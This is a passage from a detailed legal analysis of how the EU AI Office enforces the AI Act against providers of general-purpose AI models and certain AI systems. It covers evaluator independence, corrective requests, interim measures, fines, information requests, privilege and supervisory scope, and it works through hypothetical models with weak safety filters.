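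Uuk compared this with older Union agencies. The European Medicines Agency bars experts who have worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the past three years, and the European Food Safety Authority requires declarations of interest covering the past five years. He accepted that AI is a small field where many people who know how to test models have worked for the companies that make them. He therefore proposed admitting recent industry staff until August 2028 and then applying stricter rules, with a 12-month ban on joining a provider after an appointment. He also wanted the Commission to take into account research funding, free computing access and seats on advisory boards, which can create dependence without an employment contract.

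The final regulation includes neither the later tightening nor the ban. It requires each expert to make a declaration of interest, which the draft did not. Members of the scientific panel make their declarations publicly under rules the European Commission adopted in 2025, but the new regulation does not itself require the AI Office to publish other evaluators' declarations.

Providers can now challenge an expert, as CCIA Europe had asked. They may submit "reasoned observations", for example that an expert is in a legal dispute with them or has ties to a competitor. The Commission may end the appointment if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert does not meet the criteria, and the evaluation can continue in the meantime. (The clause refers to observations under paragraph 4 of Article 3, although they are in paragraph 5.) The Commission may also dismiss an expert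 if a change in circumstances casts serious doubt on their independence, or if they fail to protect confidential information. It must assess experts' security arrangements before appointing them.

### Requests for changes to a model

Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may, "where necessary and appropriate", request a provider to:

- take appropriate measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54 (point a);
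- implement mitigation measures, where an evaluation under Article 92 "has given rise to serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at Union level (point b);
- restrict the supply of the model on the market, withdraw it or recall it (point c).

The Commission can fine a provider that fails to comply with a measure it has requested, so in practice the request works as an order.

Point (a) leaves out Article 55, which contains the extra duties for models with systemic risk. Those duties apply "in addition to" the ones in Articles 53 and 54, in the words of Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, so a reference to Article 53 can hardly include them. The Digital Omnibus left this wording unchanged in July 2026. Read literally, Article 93 gives the AI Office these options:

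| Problem | What the AI Office can request |
|---|---|
| The provider has no copyright policy (Article 53) | A policy, under point (a) |
| A provider outside the Union has no representative (Article 54) | An appointment, under point (a) |
| A filter fails against determined attackers (Article 55) | A better filter, under point (b), after an evaluation |
| The provider protects its weights poorly (Article 55) | Better security, under point (b), if an evaluation finds a serious concern about systemic risk |
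| The provider has not reported a serious incident (Article 55) | No corrective measure clearly fits, but the AI Office can demand the facts under Article 91 |

The gap affects orders to correct a problem more than it affects fines. The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines for infringing any "relevant provisions" of the Act, which must include Article 55. A company that neglects its incident reports therefore risks a fine, even though the AI Office may lack a clear power to make it fix its reporting procedure.

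A provider asked under point (a) to comply with Article 55 would have good grounds to contest the request. Recital 164, in the copy published by the Future of Life Institute, could support a broader reading of point (a), because it describes "the obligations" of model providers as enforceable through requests for appropriate measures, without singling out Articles 53 and 54. But the same sentence mentions risk mitigation only "in the case of identified systemic risks", which fits the evaluation requirement in point (b), and a recital can't change the article it explains.

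Under point (b), the AI Office would need an evaluation before it could request a better filter for Model X, even if the provider openly admitted that the current one fails. Incident reports and published research don't count as evaluations. The evaluation need not take long, because Article 92 says only that the Commission "may" request special access. Officials could consult the Board, try the published bypass on the public version of Model X and record how often it works. That might take only days, provided the results were solid enough to substantiate a serious concern.

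Point (c) allows the most drastic measures but has the fewest conditions. It requires no evaluation or finding of systemic risk, only that the measure be necessary and appropriate. On paper, the AI Office could therefore ask the provider to withdraw Model X from the market more quickly than it could ask for a repair to the filter. The necessity test should prevent most abuse, since withdrawal is not necessary where a milder measure would work. The power to "restrict" supply may be more useful than the power to withdraw a model. For example, the AI Office could ask the provider to offer the model's cyber functions only to vetted security firms until the filter works.

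The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems but not for models. For a model that customers reach through the provider's servers, both would presumably mean switching off access in the Union. For an open-weight model, withdrawal could stop new downloads from the provider's page, but a recall would achieve very little because the provider cannot control copies people already have.

### How commitments become binding

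The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue before it requests a measure. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers mitigation measures during the dialogue, the Commission may make those commitments binding by decision and declare that there are no further grounds for action.

This route avoids the evaluation that point (b) requires. The provider of Model X could promise to block the known bypass within a week, have outsiders attack the filter every month and suspend the cyber functions if more than a set share of attacks succeed. The AI Office would get specific improvements quickly, and the provider would avoid a dispute over whether it had broken the law. The procedure covers only systemic risks, so a provider can't use it to settle a disagreement about copyright or documentation, and the provider of an ordinary model can't use it at all.

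Commitments may be harder to enforce than to obtain. Article 101 lists failure to comply with "a measure requested under Article 93" as a ground for a fine but does not mention broken commitments, and a company could argue that something it volunteered was never requested. The Implementing Regulation lets the Commission reopen closed fine proceedings if the company breaks its binding commitments, but this helps only if the Commission had already opened proceedings. A carefully drafted decision would link each commitment to the Article 55 duty it serves, so that breaking the commitment would also be evidence of breaking the Act.

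### Interim measures

Evaluations and negotiations take time, and a dangerous model can reach millions of users in a day. Article 5(3) of the Implementing Regulation therefore lets the Commission order interim measures against a provider before opening proceedings that could end in a fine. These measures include "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". The case must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and the Commission must make a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to a breach at first sight. The Commission does not need an evaluation or the Board's opinion. Article 5(3) sets no maximum duration for the measures.

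Suppose an employee tells the AI Office that the company will release a successor to Model X on Friday with the same broken filter. The Commission could try to stop the release, but it would have to identify an apparent breach as well as a danger. Identifying a breach before release depends on the Commission's view that several duties, such as the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks, already apply during development.

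The main legal dispute over the regulation is whether the Commission has this power at all. CCIA Europe argued that the Act and the Union's Market Surveillance Regulation allow such measures only against AI systems, and that an implementing regulation cannot create powers that its parent law lacks. It asked the Commission to delete the clause or at least require evidence of a "direct and immediate" risk. Uuk strongly supported the clause, citing the precautionary principle in Union law and how quickly a faulty model can affect the firms and users that depend on it.

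Uuk explains why a regulator would want the power, but CCIA Europe disputes who may grant it. The Implementing Regulation cites two provisions as its legal basis. Article 92(6) allows detailed arrangements for evaluations, and Article 101(6) allows detailed arrangements and "procedural safeguards" for fine proceedings. An order that blocks a model before proceedings begin is not part of an evaluation and is hard to describe as a safeguard for the company. The regulation's recitals do not explain the power to issue such an order.

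Article 93(1)(c) offers the best support elsewhere in the Act. If the Commission can already request a restriction without an evaluation, Article 5(3) might only set out an urgent procedure for doing so. But Article 5(2) separately confirms that the Commission may use its Article 93 powers before opening proceedings, so Article 5(3) would add little unless it created something new. *Recital 162* supports "all necessary actions to monitor" the rules for models, but monitoring a product is very different from banning it.

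Comparisons with other rules support CCIA Europe's position. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a study of legal powers to halt AI, quotes the Act's provision that national authorities "shall take all appropriate provisional measures" when the operator of an AI system fails to correct it in time. The Union's legislators granted this emergency power for AI systems but wrote none in those terms for models. In the Digital Services Act, the Union's law on online platforms, they gave the Commission the power to order interim measures in the parent law itself.

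CCIA Europe's complaint that providers would have no right to be heard is weaker. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* shows that the Act already extends Article 18 of the Market Surveillance Regulation to model providers. Article 18 normally gives a company at least ten working days to comment before an authority acts. In urgent cases the authority may act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. Article 5(3) copies that exception's wording on urgency almost exactly. But the exception only determines when a company is heard, and does not create a power to act.

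The final regulation kept the draft wording that PPC Land quoted. The Commission also did not adopt two requests from Uuk, who wanted the regulation to confirm explicitly that interim measures can apply to models already on the market, and to let the Commission order them after proceedings have opened. As a result, the Commission can no longer order interim measures once it opens a formal case, and it is unclear whether measures already in place would continue.

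For a model already on sale, a request under Article 93(1)(c) would give the AI Office a more secure legal basis. The Act itself grants that power, and Article 101 expressly provides for a fine if the provider refuses, but does not mention interim measures. Article 5(3) would matter most for an unreleased model, because it is less certain that a power to restrict, withdraw or recall covers a product that nobody can yet obtain.

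## What happens if a provider refuses or gives a misleading answer?

If the provider of Model X ignored the request about its filter, or left the worst test results out of its answer, the AI Office would rely mainly on the threat of a fine under Article 101. Articles 91 to 93 do not allow it to search the provider's offices.

### The fine and its ceiling

Article 101, on the European Commission's website, allows the Commission to fine a model provider for:

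- infringing the relevant provisions of the Act;
- failing to comply with a request under Article 91, or supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
- failing to carry out a measure that the Commission has requested under Article 93;
- failing to give access to a model for an evaluation under Article 92.

The Commission can fine a provider only if it acted intentionally or negligently. Suppose a provider sends the test results of an older version of its model by mistake. If nobody at the company checked the version number, that looks like negligence. If an outside laboratory had mislabelled the files in a way that reasonable checks would miss, the Commission should have no ground for a fine, though the provider would still have to send the correct results.

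The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. For a provider with a turnover of EUR 40 billion, the maximum is EUR 1.2 billion. For any provider with a turnover below EUR 500 million, it is EUR 15 million, which is 7.5% of turnover for a provider with EUR 200 million. A fine of that size could be crushing for a young laboratory that has trained a powerful model but sold very little.

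Christoph gives a lower maximum fine, 1% of turnover or EUR 7.5 million, for providers that fail to answer a request or refuse access to a model. Article 101 has no such lower maximum, and neither did its original version, which is reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The lower figures may come from Article 99, which in 2024 applied them to companies that mislead national authorities.

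In EU competition cases, Regulation 1/2003 caps fines at 1% of turnover for withholding information and 10% for breaking the competition rules themselves (EUR-Lex, 2009). A company with a serious breach to hide might decide to risk the smaller fine. The AI Act sets the same ceiling for both offences, so hiding evidence doesn't lower a provider's maximum fine, although the provider may still hope that nobody finds out. Article 101 leaves open whether the Commission could fine a provider up to the full ceiling twice, once for the breach and once for lying about it.

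Most fines should fall well below the maximum, because the Commission must keep them proportionate and consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement. It must also consider any commitments the provider has made under Article 93 or in a code of practice. A provider that notices an error in its answer has good reason to correct it quickly, since this shortens the infringement and makes it harder to portray as deliberate.

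The AI Office may also test a model for compliance when the information it has gathered is insufficient, which is easy to show if the provider has refused to answer. Article 53 requires providers to cooperate with the Commission, so the Commission could request cooperation as a corrective measure under Article 93. If the provider still refused, the Commission might argue that restricting the model's supply had become necessary.

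### Whether a request binds at once

A provider might argue that it can ignore an Article 91 request until the Commission adopts a formal decision. The argument comes from competition law. Article 18 of Regulation 1/2003 lets the Commission ask for information "by simple request or by decision" (Better Regulation's *Article 18 Requests for information*). A company may decline to answer a simple request, but any answer it gives must not be misleading. Article 91 mentions only a "request".

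| | Simple request in competition law | Decision in competition law | Request under Article 91 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for a misleading answer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fine for an incomplete answer | Only if the gaps make it incorrect or misleading | Yes | Yes |
| Fine for no answer | No | Yes | Yes, under Article 101 |
| Daily penalties until the company answers | No | Yes | None in Article 101 |
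| Highest fine | 1% of turnover | 1% of turnover | 3% of turnover or EUR 15 million |

Article 91 gives a provider some support for treating a request as voluntary. A request must mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, but it need not mention a fine for silence. This resembles the wording for simple requests in competition law, which are voluntary. Mätzler reports that the AI Office also titled its first letters, in August 2026, "Simple request for information".

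The case for a binding duty is stronger. Under Article 91(5), as published on the European Commission's website, the provider or its representative "shall supply the information requested", and Article 101 expressly allows a fine for failing to comply with a request. If Article 91 requests were voluntary, the Commission would have no way to compel an answer, because the article does not provide for a second, stricter kind of request. The Union's legislators could have written a two-step system, as they did in the Digital Markets Act, the Union's law on the largest online platforms, whose Article 21 also distinguishes a simple request from a decision (Better Regulation's *Article 21 Requests for information*). Virkkunen has taken the same view, telling the European Parliament that requests for information "will become mandatory" in August 2026, according to Agence Europe.

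Whether an Article 91 letter is binding also affects when a provider can go to court. Under the Union's treaties, a company can generally challenge an act that has binding legal effects on it, but it has only about two months to do so. If the letter binds at once, a provider that thinks the questions go too far must sue within that time. If it does not bind, a court would probably reject the challenge as premature. A provider that receives a letter headed "simple request" can't be sure whether it is binding.

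If a provider doesn't answer a letter, the Commission could avoid the dispute by issuing a formal decision that repeats the questions and warns of a fine for not responding. This would take a few more weeks but remove the provider's best excuse.

### No daily penalties

A fine punishes a refusal after it has happened. Competition law also has periodic penalty payments, which can add up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover for each day until it answers. When the Commission demanded internal documents from Meta in 2020, it warned of a penalty of EUR 8 million a day, according to The Irish Times' *Meta loses court battle with European Commission over request* (2023).

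The AI Office probably cannot impose periodic penalty payments on a model provider. Article 101 mentions a "fine or periodic penalty payment" when it lists the factors that determine the amount, but the power it grants covers only fines. The European Commission's Implementing Regulation also refers to periodic penalty payments in its rules on time limits. Those passages follow Regulation 1/2003 almost word for word, so the drafters may have just copied the phrase. A provider would have a strong case against a periodic penalty payment based only on these references.

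At the rate that competition law allows, daily penalties would take 219 days to reach 3% of a company's annual turnover, so the AI Office can threaten a fine of comparable size. But a daily penalty gives the company a reason to answer promptly, while a fine comes only at the end of a proceeding that may take many months. Until then, the AI Office can only warn the company that a longer refusal will mean a larger fine.

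### Recent cases in other fields

The Commission has seldom punished companies for poor answers. It imposed its first fine for an incomplete reply in an antitrust case in September 2025, according to White & Case's *European Commission imposes first ever fine for incomplete reply to information request*. Eurofield, a maker of synthetic turf, and its former parent company had to pay EUR 172,000. Miotto's *European Commission imposes unprecedented fine for incomplete information in an antitrust investigation* reports that the Commission began to doubt Eurofield's reply when it compared it with documents from dawn raids. Bird & Bird's *Avoiding risks when responding to competition authority information requests* infers from the case that the Commission will generally give a company a second chance by asking again in a formal decision.

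The AI Office cannot obtain documents through dawn raids, so it would have to check a provider's answers against the provider's own Model Report, the results of an evaluation, or a whistleblower's account.

A larger case began in July 2026, when the Commission accused the online retailer Temu of obstructing an inspection in Dublin during an investigation into possible foreign subsidies. According to the European Commission's *Commission sends Statement of Grounds to Temu over possible obstruction of inspection*, Temu failed to comply with several basic requests during the four-day visit in December 2025. Officials had asked for specific books and records, and for information about the company's IT systems and how it organised and managed its business in the Union. Temu could be fined up to 1% of its turnover, according to Landauro's Reuters report, *Temu hit with EU charges for not cooperating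 in December raid*. Temu (2026) rejects the accusation and says it complied with every request.

The Commission's findings are preliminary, and they concern an inspection rather than a letter. But the case shows that the Commission will pursue a company over the kind of routine facts about its organisation that an AI regulator also needs. The Commission made formal accusations almost eight months after the inspection, and a fine would take longer.

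### From opening a case to a fine

The Implementing Regulation sets out the procedure for all fines under Article 101, so the Commission must follow the same steps whether it fines a provider for ignoring a request for information or over a dangerous model.

The Commission opens proceedings over conduct listed in Article 101. If it later finds no grounds for a fine, it must close the case by a decision, but it can reopen the case if that decision relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information.

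The Commission sends the provider its preliminary findings, and the provider has at least 21 days to respond. The provider can ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline, and the Commission must weigh those reasons against the harm a delay would do to the case. The Commission may ignore anything that arrives late.

The provider replies in writing, in any official language of the Union. The regulation does not provide for an oral hearing. The reply may not exceed 50 pages of up to 4,700 characters each, enough for nearly 40,000 words of English. Annexes do not count towards the limit if they contain only evidence and are proportionate in number and length. The reply must itself be correct, complete and not misleading.

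The provider must sign its documents with a qualified electronic signature, a secure form that Union law recognises. If a file won't open, contains a virus or has a signature that the Commission can't verify, it legally counts as not received, though the provider gets a chance to fix the problem. Under the same regulation, the Commission decides the method and duration when a provider shares information "in real or near real-time" through an API. For Model X, that information could be a live count of the attacks that the filter blocks. Article 91 does not mention continuous feeds, so a provider might contest whether one request can require them.

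Once the provider has the preliminary findings, it can ask to see the evidence. It receives every document the findings mention, with other people's business secrets redacted. A small number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see the whole file without redactions, but they may not show the provider the documents or tell it what they contain. If one of these people goes to work for the provider or a competitor within three years of the investigation, both that person and the provider must inform the Commission.

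Giving access to outside specialists but not to the provider's own staff makes sense when the file contains competitors' secrets. Suppose the Commission compares the filter in Model X with a competitor's better one. An outside expert can check whether the two tests were equally hard without the provider's staff seeing the competitor's results. But the engineers who know Model X best can't help the expert interpret the secret documents. The outside team has one week to ask the Commission for a version that the provider may see, or for access for more outside specialists. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document from the outside team too. The file excludes the internal papers of the Commission, the AI Board, the scientific panel and national authorities.

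The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the conduct or, if the conduct continues, from the day it stops. Competition law allows only three years for offences over information requests. The five years restart whenever the Commission requests information or access to a model, invites the provider to a structured dialogue, or opens proceedings, but the total may not exceed ten years, not counting time spent in court. For example, if a provider gave a misleading answer on 1 October 2026, the Commission would have until October 2031 to fine it. A further request in October 2030 would extend this to October 2035, and the outer limit would be October 2036. Once a fine is final, the Commission has five years to collect it.

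The provider can challenge the fine in the Union's courts, starting with the General Court. Article 101 gives the Court of Justice of the European Union, which includes both the General Court and the higher Court of Justice, "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines. The judges can therefore cancel, reduce or increase the fine set by the Commission, so a provider with a weak case risks a larger fine by appealing.

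### Limits on what the AI Office can demand

A provider can lawfully refuse to answer some questions. Most of the case law comes from competition investigations, but the courts have treated the protections for companies under investigation as general principles of Union law. Article 91 also contains a necessity test much like the one in competition law. The same limits should therefore apply to the AI Office's requests.

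#### Necessity and proportionality

The leading recent case is *Meta Platforms Ireland v Commission*, which began with an investigation into Facebook's use of data and its Marketplace service. According to Alessi's *T-451/20* (2026), the Commission first asked for categories of internal documents and received only a few. It then ordered Meta to run a list of search terms over employees' files. After months of negotiation, the Commission cut the search from 58 employees to three, but Meta still handed over almost a million documents.

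Meta objected that the search terms would inevitably catch many irrelevant documents. The General Court dismissed the challenge in May 2023. It held that a request satisfies the necessity test if, when sending it, the Commission "could reasonably suppose" that the information may help it determine whether the suspected infringement took place. The Commission did not have to justify every search term.

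In February 2026, Advocate General Rantos, whose advice does not bind the Court of Justice, proposed that the Court dismiss Meta's appeals. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Rantos proposes the dismissal of the appeals by Meta Platforms* (2026), he considered that judges cannot assess necessity and proportionality by quantity alone.

This gives the AI Office considerable freedom. A provider that objects only to the number of documents will probably lose. It has a better chance if it can show that a question is unrelated to the stated purpose, or that a less intrusive question would work as well. The comparison with competition law is imperfect, because there the Commission must describe the infringement it suspects, which limits the search. Article 91 requires no suspicion, so the limit has to come from the purpose of the request and the duties it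 concerns. A court may therefore expect the AI Office to define that purpose with particular care.

In its judgment, the General Court reviewed only the search terms that Meta had specifically challenged, and explained that striking out one term would leave the others in force. A provider that considers one of six questions in a letter excessive would therefore be wise to answer the other five on time and object to the sixth.

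Some of the documents contained sensitive personal data and had nothing to do with Meta's business. As a compromise, Meta could submit these through a virtual data room, where officials examined them before deciding what they needed for the case. The Court accepted the data room as adequate protection, but did not require it for business documents that also contained personal data. The AI Office could use a similar arrangement if it ever had to read users' conversations with a model.

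#### Self-incrimination

In *Orkem* (1989), a case about a suspected cartel in the plastics industry, the Court of Justice held that a company must supply facts and existing documents even if they help to prove an infringement. But the Commission may not force the company to admit the infringement, because it has to prove the infringement itself. The Court struck out questions that would have required Orkem to acknowledge taking part in an unlawful agreement.

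For Model X, the AI Office can ask how often testers got past the filter before release, who approved the release and which results that person had seen. It should not ask, "Why did you release the model without adequate safeguards?" The provider could not give a reason without conceding that the safeguards were inadequate.

*Orkem* gives an AI provider only limited protection, because much of the damaging evidence should already exist in the test records and incident reports that Article 55 requires for models with systemic risk. The provider has to hand that evidence over.

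#### Legal advice

Whether a provider may withhold confidential legal advice depends on which lawyer gave it. In *AM&S* (1982), the Court of Justice protected communications between a company and an independent lawyer entitled to practise in a Member State. Orrick (2024), a law firm, describes the rule as covering outside lawyers qualified anywhere in the European Economic Area (the Union plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), whether or not the advice relates to litigation. In *Akzo Nobel* (2010), the Court refused to extend the protection to in-house lawyers, reasoning that an employee is not independent enough of the employer.

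The rule is awkward for American developers. A provider can keep a memo on whether Model X complies with the Act confidential if an outside lawyer in Brussels wrote it, but the AI Office can demand the same memo if it came from the company's general counsel in California or from an outside lawyer in New York without a European qualification. American law protects the memo in all three cases, so a company may have years of candid internal advice that it didn't expect a foreign regulator to read.

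A provider cannot make a test report privileged by attaching it to an email to its lawyer, because the report existed independently of the legal advice. Orrick notes that the Commission can fine a company that wrongly claims legal privilege to avoid handing over information.

### Protection of trade secrets

A provider can't refuse to answer because the answer contains a trade secret. Test methods, safeguards and source code are among a developer's most valuable secrets, and they are also what the AI Office most needs to see. *Article 78* of the Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, instead requires the Commission and everyone else involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain, including trade secrets and source code. They must also secure it against cyberattacks and delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained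 it for.

The confidentiality rule in Article 78 makes an exception for the cases in Article 5 of the Union's Trade Secrets Directive. These include disclosures made in the public interest to reveal wrongdoing, so a company cannot use the rule to silence a whistleblower.

The rule protects sensitive material only as well as the Commission secures it. A fine may deter a company from breaking the law, but once the details of a safeguard are stolen, no remedy can make them secret again. That risk supports BSA's proposal that officials examine the most sensitive material while the developer keeps custody of it.

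Fine proceedings also put confidential information at risk, because the Commission may need to show one company's documents to another. If the Commission uses a rival's test results in its case against the provider of Model X, it can require the rival to mark the confidential passages, justify each claim and supply a redacted version. If the rival fails to do so, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. If the Commission rejects a confidentiality claim, the company has one week to object. The Commission can still order disclosure by a reasoned decision, but it must then wait at least another week before releasing the document, during which the company can ask a court to stop the release.

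## Which AI systems does the AI Office supervise in place of national authorities?

The AI Office cannot search a model provider's offices, and it probably cannot charge a provider for each day that it withholds an answer. With some AI systems, it can do both. Article 75(1) of the Act, as amended by the Digital Omnibus, makes the AI Office the only authority that enforces the Act against the providers of two kinds of system:

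- a system based on a general-purpose AI model, where the same company or corporate group developed both (the same-company rule);
- a system that is, or forms part of, a very large online platform or search engine (the platform rule).

The Commission designates services as "very large" under the Digital Services Act if they have at least 45 million monthly users in the Union.

The original text, which appears in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 75 Mutual Assistance, Market Surveillance and Control of General-Purpose AI Systems*, did not make the AI Office's role exclusive, so both the AI Office and a national authority could have supervised the maker of a chatbot. It also did not cover sister companies or platforms, and it contained no exceptions. It gave the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority but no special procedure for using them.

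### The same-company rule and its exceptions

The amended article refers to providers in the "same undertaking". In competition law, an undertaking is an economic unit, normally a parent company and the subsidiaries it controls. If the term has the same meaning here, the rule covers a chatbot from one subsidiary that runs on a model from another. It would not cover a software company that owns a quarter of an AI laboratory without controlling it, so national authorities would supervise that company's main product even if it runs on the laboratory's model.

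Four exceptions keep systems with national authorities even though the same company developed the model:

| Exception | Example |
|---|---|
| Systems related to products that fall under the EU product laws in Annex I | A tool that looks for tumours in scans, sold as a medical device |
| Critical infrastructure (Annex III, point 2) | A safety component that controls the pressure in a gas network |
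| Systems that police forces, border authorities or financial institutions provide | A credit-scoring tool that a bank builds on its own model |
| The administration of justice (Annex III, point 8) | A tool that helps judges to research facts and law |

These areas are exceptions because most of them already have specialist supervisors, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*. The AI Office supervises everything else that meets the same-company rule, including high-risk uses such as recruitment and exam scoring. Point 8 of Annex III also lists systems for influencing elections, but the exception mentions only justice, so the AI Office supervises those systems too.

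The exception for police and banks appears to contain a drafting error. It applies "insofar as those AI systems fall under Article 74(6)", but Article 74(6) covers only financial institutions, while Article 74(8) covers police and border authorities. Read literally, the exception would never apply to the police. The sensible reading is that the condition limits only the exception for financial institutions. Few police forces train their own general-purpose models, so a court may never have to decide the question.

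### The platform rule

The Commission already supervises the largest platforms and search engines under the Digital Services Act. Recital 32 of the Omnibus presents the platform rule as a way to keep the Commission's enforcement of that law coherent with its enforcement of the AI Act. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) lists AI features inside Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and Google Search among those the AI Office now supervises.

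This rule applies no matter who developed the model. If a large online marketplace runs its shopping assistant on another company's model, the AI Office still supervises the assistant.

Because the four exceptions apply only to the same-company rule, the platform rule could conflict with Article 74(6). Suppose a marketplace's corporate group includes a bank, and the bank's credit-scoring tool is part of the marketplace's checkout. The platform rule makes the AI Office responsible for supervising the tool, but Article 74(6), which the Omnibus did not amend, makes the national financial supervisor responsible. The wording of Article 75(1) favours the AI Office, but under the recitals, responsibility should stay with national authorities where a sector has its own supervision, which favours the financial supervisor.

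A platform also has to assess and reduce its risks under the Digital Services Act and submit to independent audits. Recital 32 makes that work the "first point of entry" for assessing AI inside the platform, though the AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act. The Commission teams enforcing the two laws may use information obtained under one to enforce the other only if the company agrees. If the company refuses, the AI Office has to request the company's tests of its assistant even when the Digital Services Act team already has them.

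### When the rules cover deployers

The AI Office supervises a deployer in place of national authorities only if the deployer is also the system's provider or belongs to the same undertaking as the provider. In the recruitment example, the Office would supervise a large developer that used its own CV-ranking tool to hire staff, while national authorities would supervise all other employers that used the tool.

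An employer's duties include matters such as whether a person checks the rankings. But a biased ranking could result from either the tool or the way an employer uses it, so neither authority would be responsible for the whole case.

### Three products

ChatGPT falls under both the same-company rule and the platform rule, because OpenAI develops the chatbot and its models, and the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that its 159.1 million search users in the Union are only part of its audience, and that the new duties under the Digital Services Act apply to the search function. The platform rule may therefore cover only part of ChatGPT, but the same-company rule covers the rest. A chatbot from a smaller model developer would come under the same-company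 rule alone. In either case, a travel agency that uses the chatbot to answer customers is a deployer outside the developer's group, so a national authority supervises it.

Suppose a software firm sells hospitals a tool that looks for fractures in X-rays, using a model from a large developer. National authorities supervise the firm and the hospitals, while the AI Office supervises only the model. If the developer bought the firm, the same-company rule would apply, but the exception for medical devices would keep the tool under national supervision. If the firm also sold a tool for drafting appointment letters, which is not a medical device, the purchase would move that tool to the AI Office's supervision.

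Supervision of the letter-drafting tool could also pass to the AI Office without a takeover, if the firm retrained the model so heavily that the firm became the provider of a new one. The firm would then have developed both the model and the system, and on a literal reading the AI Office would become its supervisor. A small firm might not expect a technical decision about training to change who supervises it.

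If the owner of a large social network builds an assistant into it using its own model, both rules apply. If the owner licenses the model but offers the assistant under its own name, it is still the assistant's provider, and the platform rule applies.

The rule produces an odd result when a start-up supplies the network's assistant under the start-up's own name. The AI Office would supervise the start-up as the provider of a system integrated into the platform. A national authority would supervise the network's use of the assistant, because the network would be only a deployer and belong to a different undertaking. Leaving the larger company to a national authority is hard to reconcile with the rule's aim of bringing the most influential platforms under the Commission.

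### Requests for information about systems

Articles 75a to 75d set out the AI Office's powers over the systems it supervises. According to National Law Review, these powers closely resemble those of European competition regulators.

Suppose the provider of Model X also runs Chatbot X, whose image tool produces realistic nude pictures of real people without their consent. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited companies from placing a system on the market if such pictures are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. The AI Office can look into this on its own initiative or after a complaint, which anyone can make. It needs reasonable grounds for suspicion to open a formal investigation, but it can use its powers before opening one.

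ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office* reproduces the rules on requests for information. As in competition law, the AI Office can choose between a voluntary simple request and a binding decision. A simple request must tell the company that it has no obligation to answer, while a decision must mention the company's right to go to the Court of Justice. For Chatbot X, a simple request might do for a description of the image filter. The AI Office would be wise to use a decision for internal reports of people getting past it.

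It is unclear whether a company can be fined for an incomplete answer to a simple request. Article 75a does not require a simple request to warn about incomplete answers, but Article 75c allows a fine for incomplete information in reply to any "request". A company that was not warned would have a good argument against a fine.

Article 75a also bears on whether a model provider must answer a request under Article 91. Article 75a explicitly provides for a voluntary form of request for AI systems, but Article 91 has no such wording. This supports the view that Article 91 requests are binding, but only modestly, because the Union's legislators wrote the two articles two years apart and may not have compared them.

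The AI Office can also order a company to provide access to a system and explain the system. Because the Office has the general powers of a market surveillance authority, it can obtain a product under a cover identity. Officials could open an ordinary account with Chatbot X and try to produce the banned pictures, and the company wouldn't know which user to treat differently.

An order to keep data may matter more than any of these. If Chatbot X deletes its users' prompts after 30 days, the evidence of how often people abuse the image tool could disappear before a formal request arrives. Under Article 75a(6), the AI Office can require the company to retain all the data and documents the Office considers necessary. The company would then hold intimate pictures of people who want them erased, so the AI Office should limit the order to what it needs, such as logs and a secured sample.

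The AI Office may appoint independent outside experts and auditors for technical help, or borrow specialists from national authorities that agree. It must share their findings with the relevant national authorities. Article 75a requires outside experts to be independent but omits the detailed checks on past contracts and shared ownership that apply to people who evaluate models.

### Inspections

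The AI Office can inspect a company remotely or on site. On site, officials may enter business premises, examine and copy records, question staff and record their answers, and seal rooms or files for as long as the inspection requires. They must tell the company the subject and purpose of the investigation, the possible fines and its right to go to court.

If national law requires a judge's permission for an inspection, the AI Office must apply for it, and it can do so in advance in case the company resists. The judge checks whether the planned search is arbitrary or excessive, and may ask why the AI Office suspects a breach and how serious the breach would be. But the judge may not question whether the inspection is necessary or demand the AI Office's file. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can decide whether the inspection decision is lawful.

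Competition law divides the work in the same way, which prevents 27 national court systems from applying different tests to the Commission's cases. For the company, this means the judge who can refuse officials entry sees only the AI Office's account of the evidence, while the Union's courts usually rule long after the search.

Officials can search only premises in the Union. Many AI developers do their research in the United States and keep mainly sales, legal and policy staff in Europe, so a search of a Dublin office might not find an engineer's notes. However, officials may examine data "irrespective of the medium on which they are stored". What a search finds could therefore depend largely on whether they can make staff in Dublin open files on an American server.

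### Commitments and non-compliance decisions

A company under investigation can offer commitments. For example, the provider of Chatbot X might promise to block edits to photographs of real people and report monthly on attempts to get around the block. If the AI Office accepts the commitments, it issues a decision that makes them binding and ends the case. Under *Article 75b*, it can reopen the case if the facts change materially, the company breaks its commitments, or the decision relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. If the commitments would not ensure compliance, the AI Office must reject them in a decision that gives its reasons.

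Otherwise, the AI Office sends the company preliminary findings, including the corrections it is considering. If it confirms the findings, it adopts a non-compliance decision that orders the company to comply within a reasonable period. The company must explain how it will do so and later report the steps it has taken. If the AI Office finds no grounds for such a decision, it must formally close the case. It publishes non-compliance decisions and binding commitments, including the company's name and any penalty.

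It may also recover the full cost of its supervision and enforcement, including staff time, but only when a company has not complied, so a company it clears should pay nothing.

### Fines and daily penalties

The AI Office applies the fines in Article 99, whose amounts the Omnibus left unchanged. For large companies, the ceiling is the higher of a fixed sum and a percentage of worldwide turnover:

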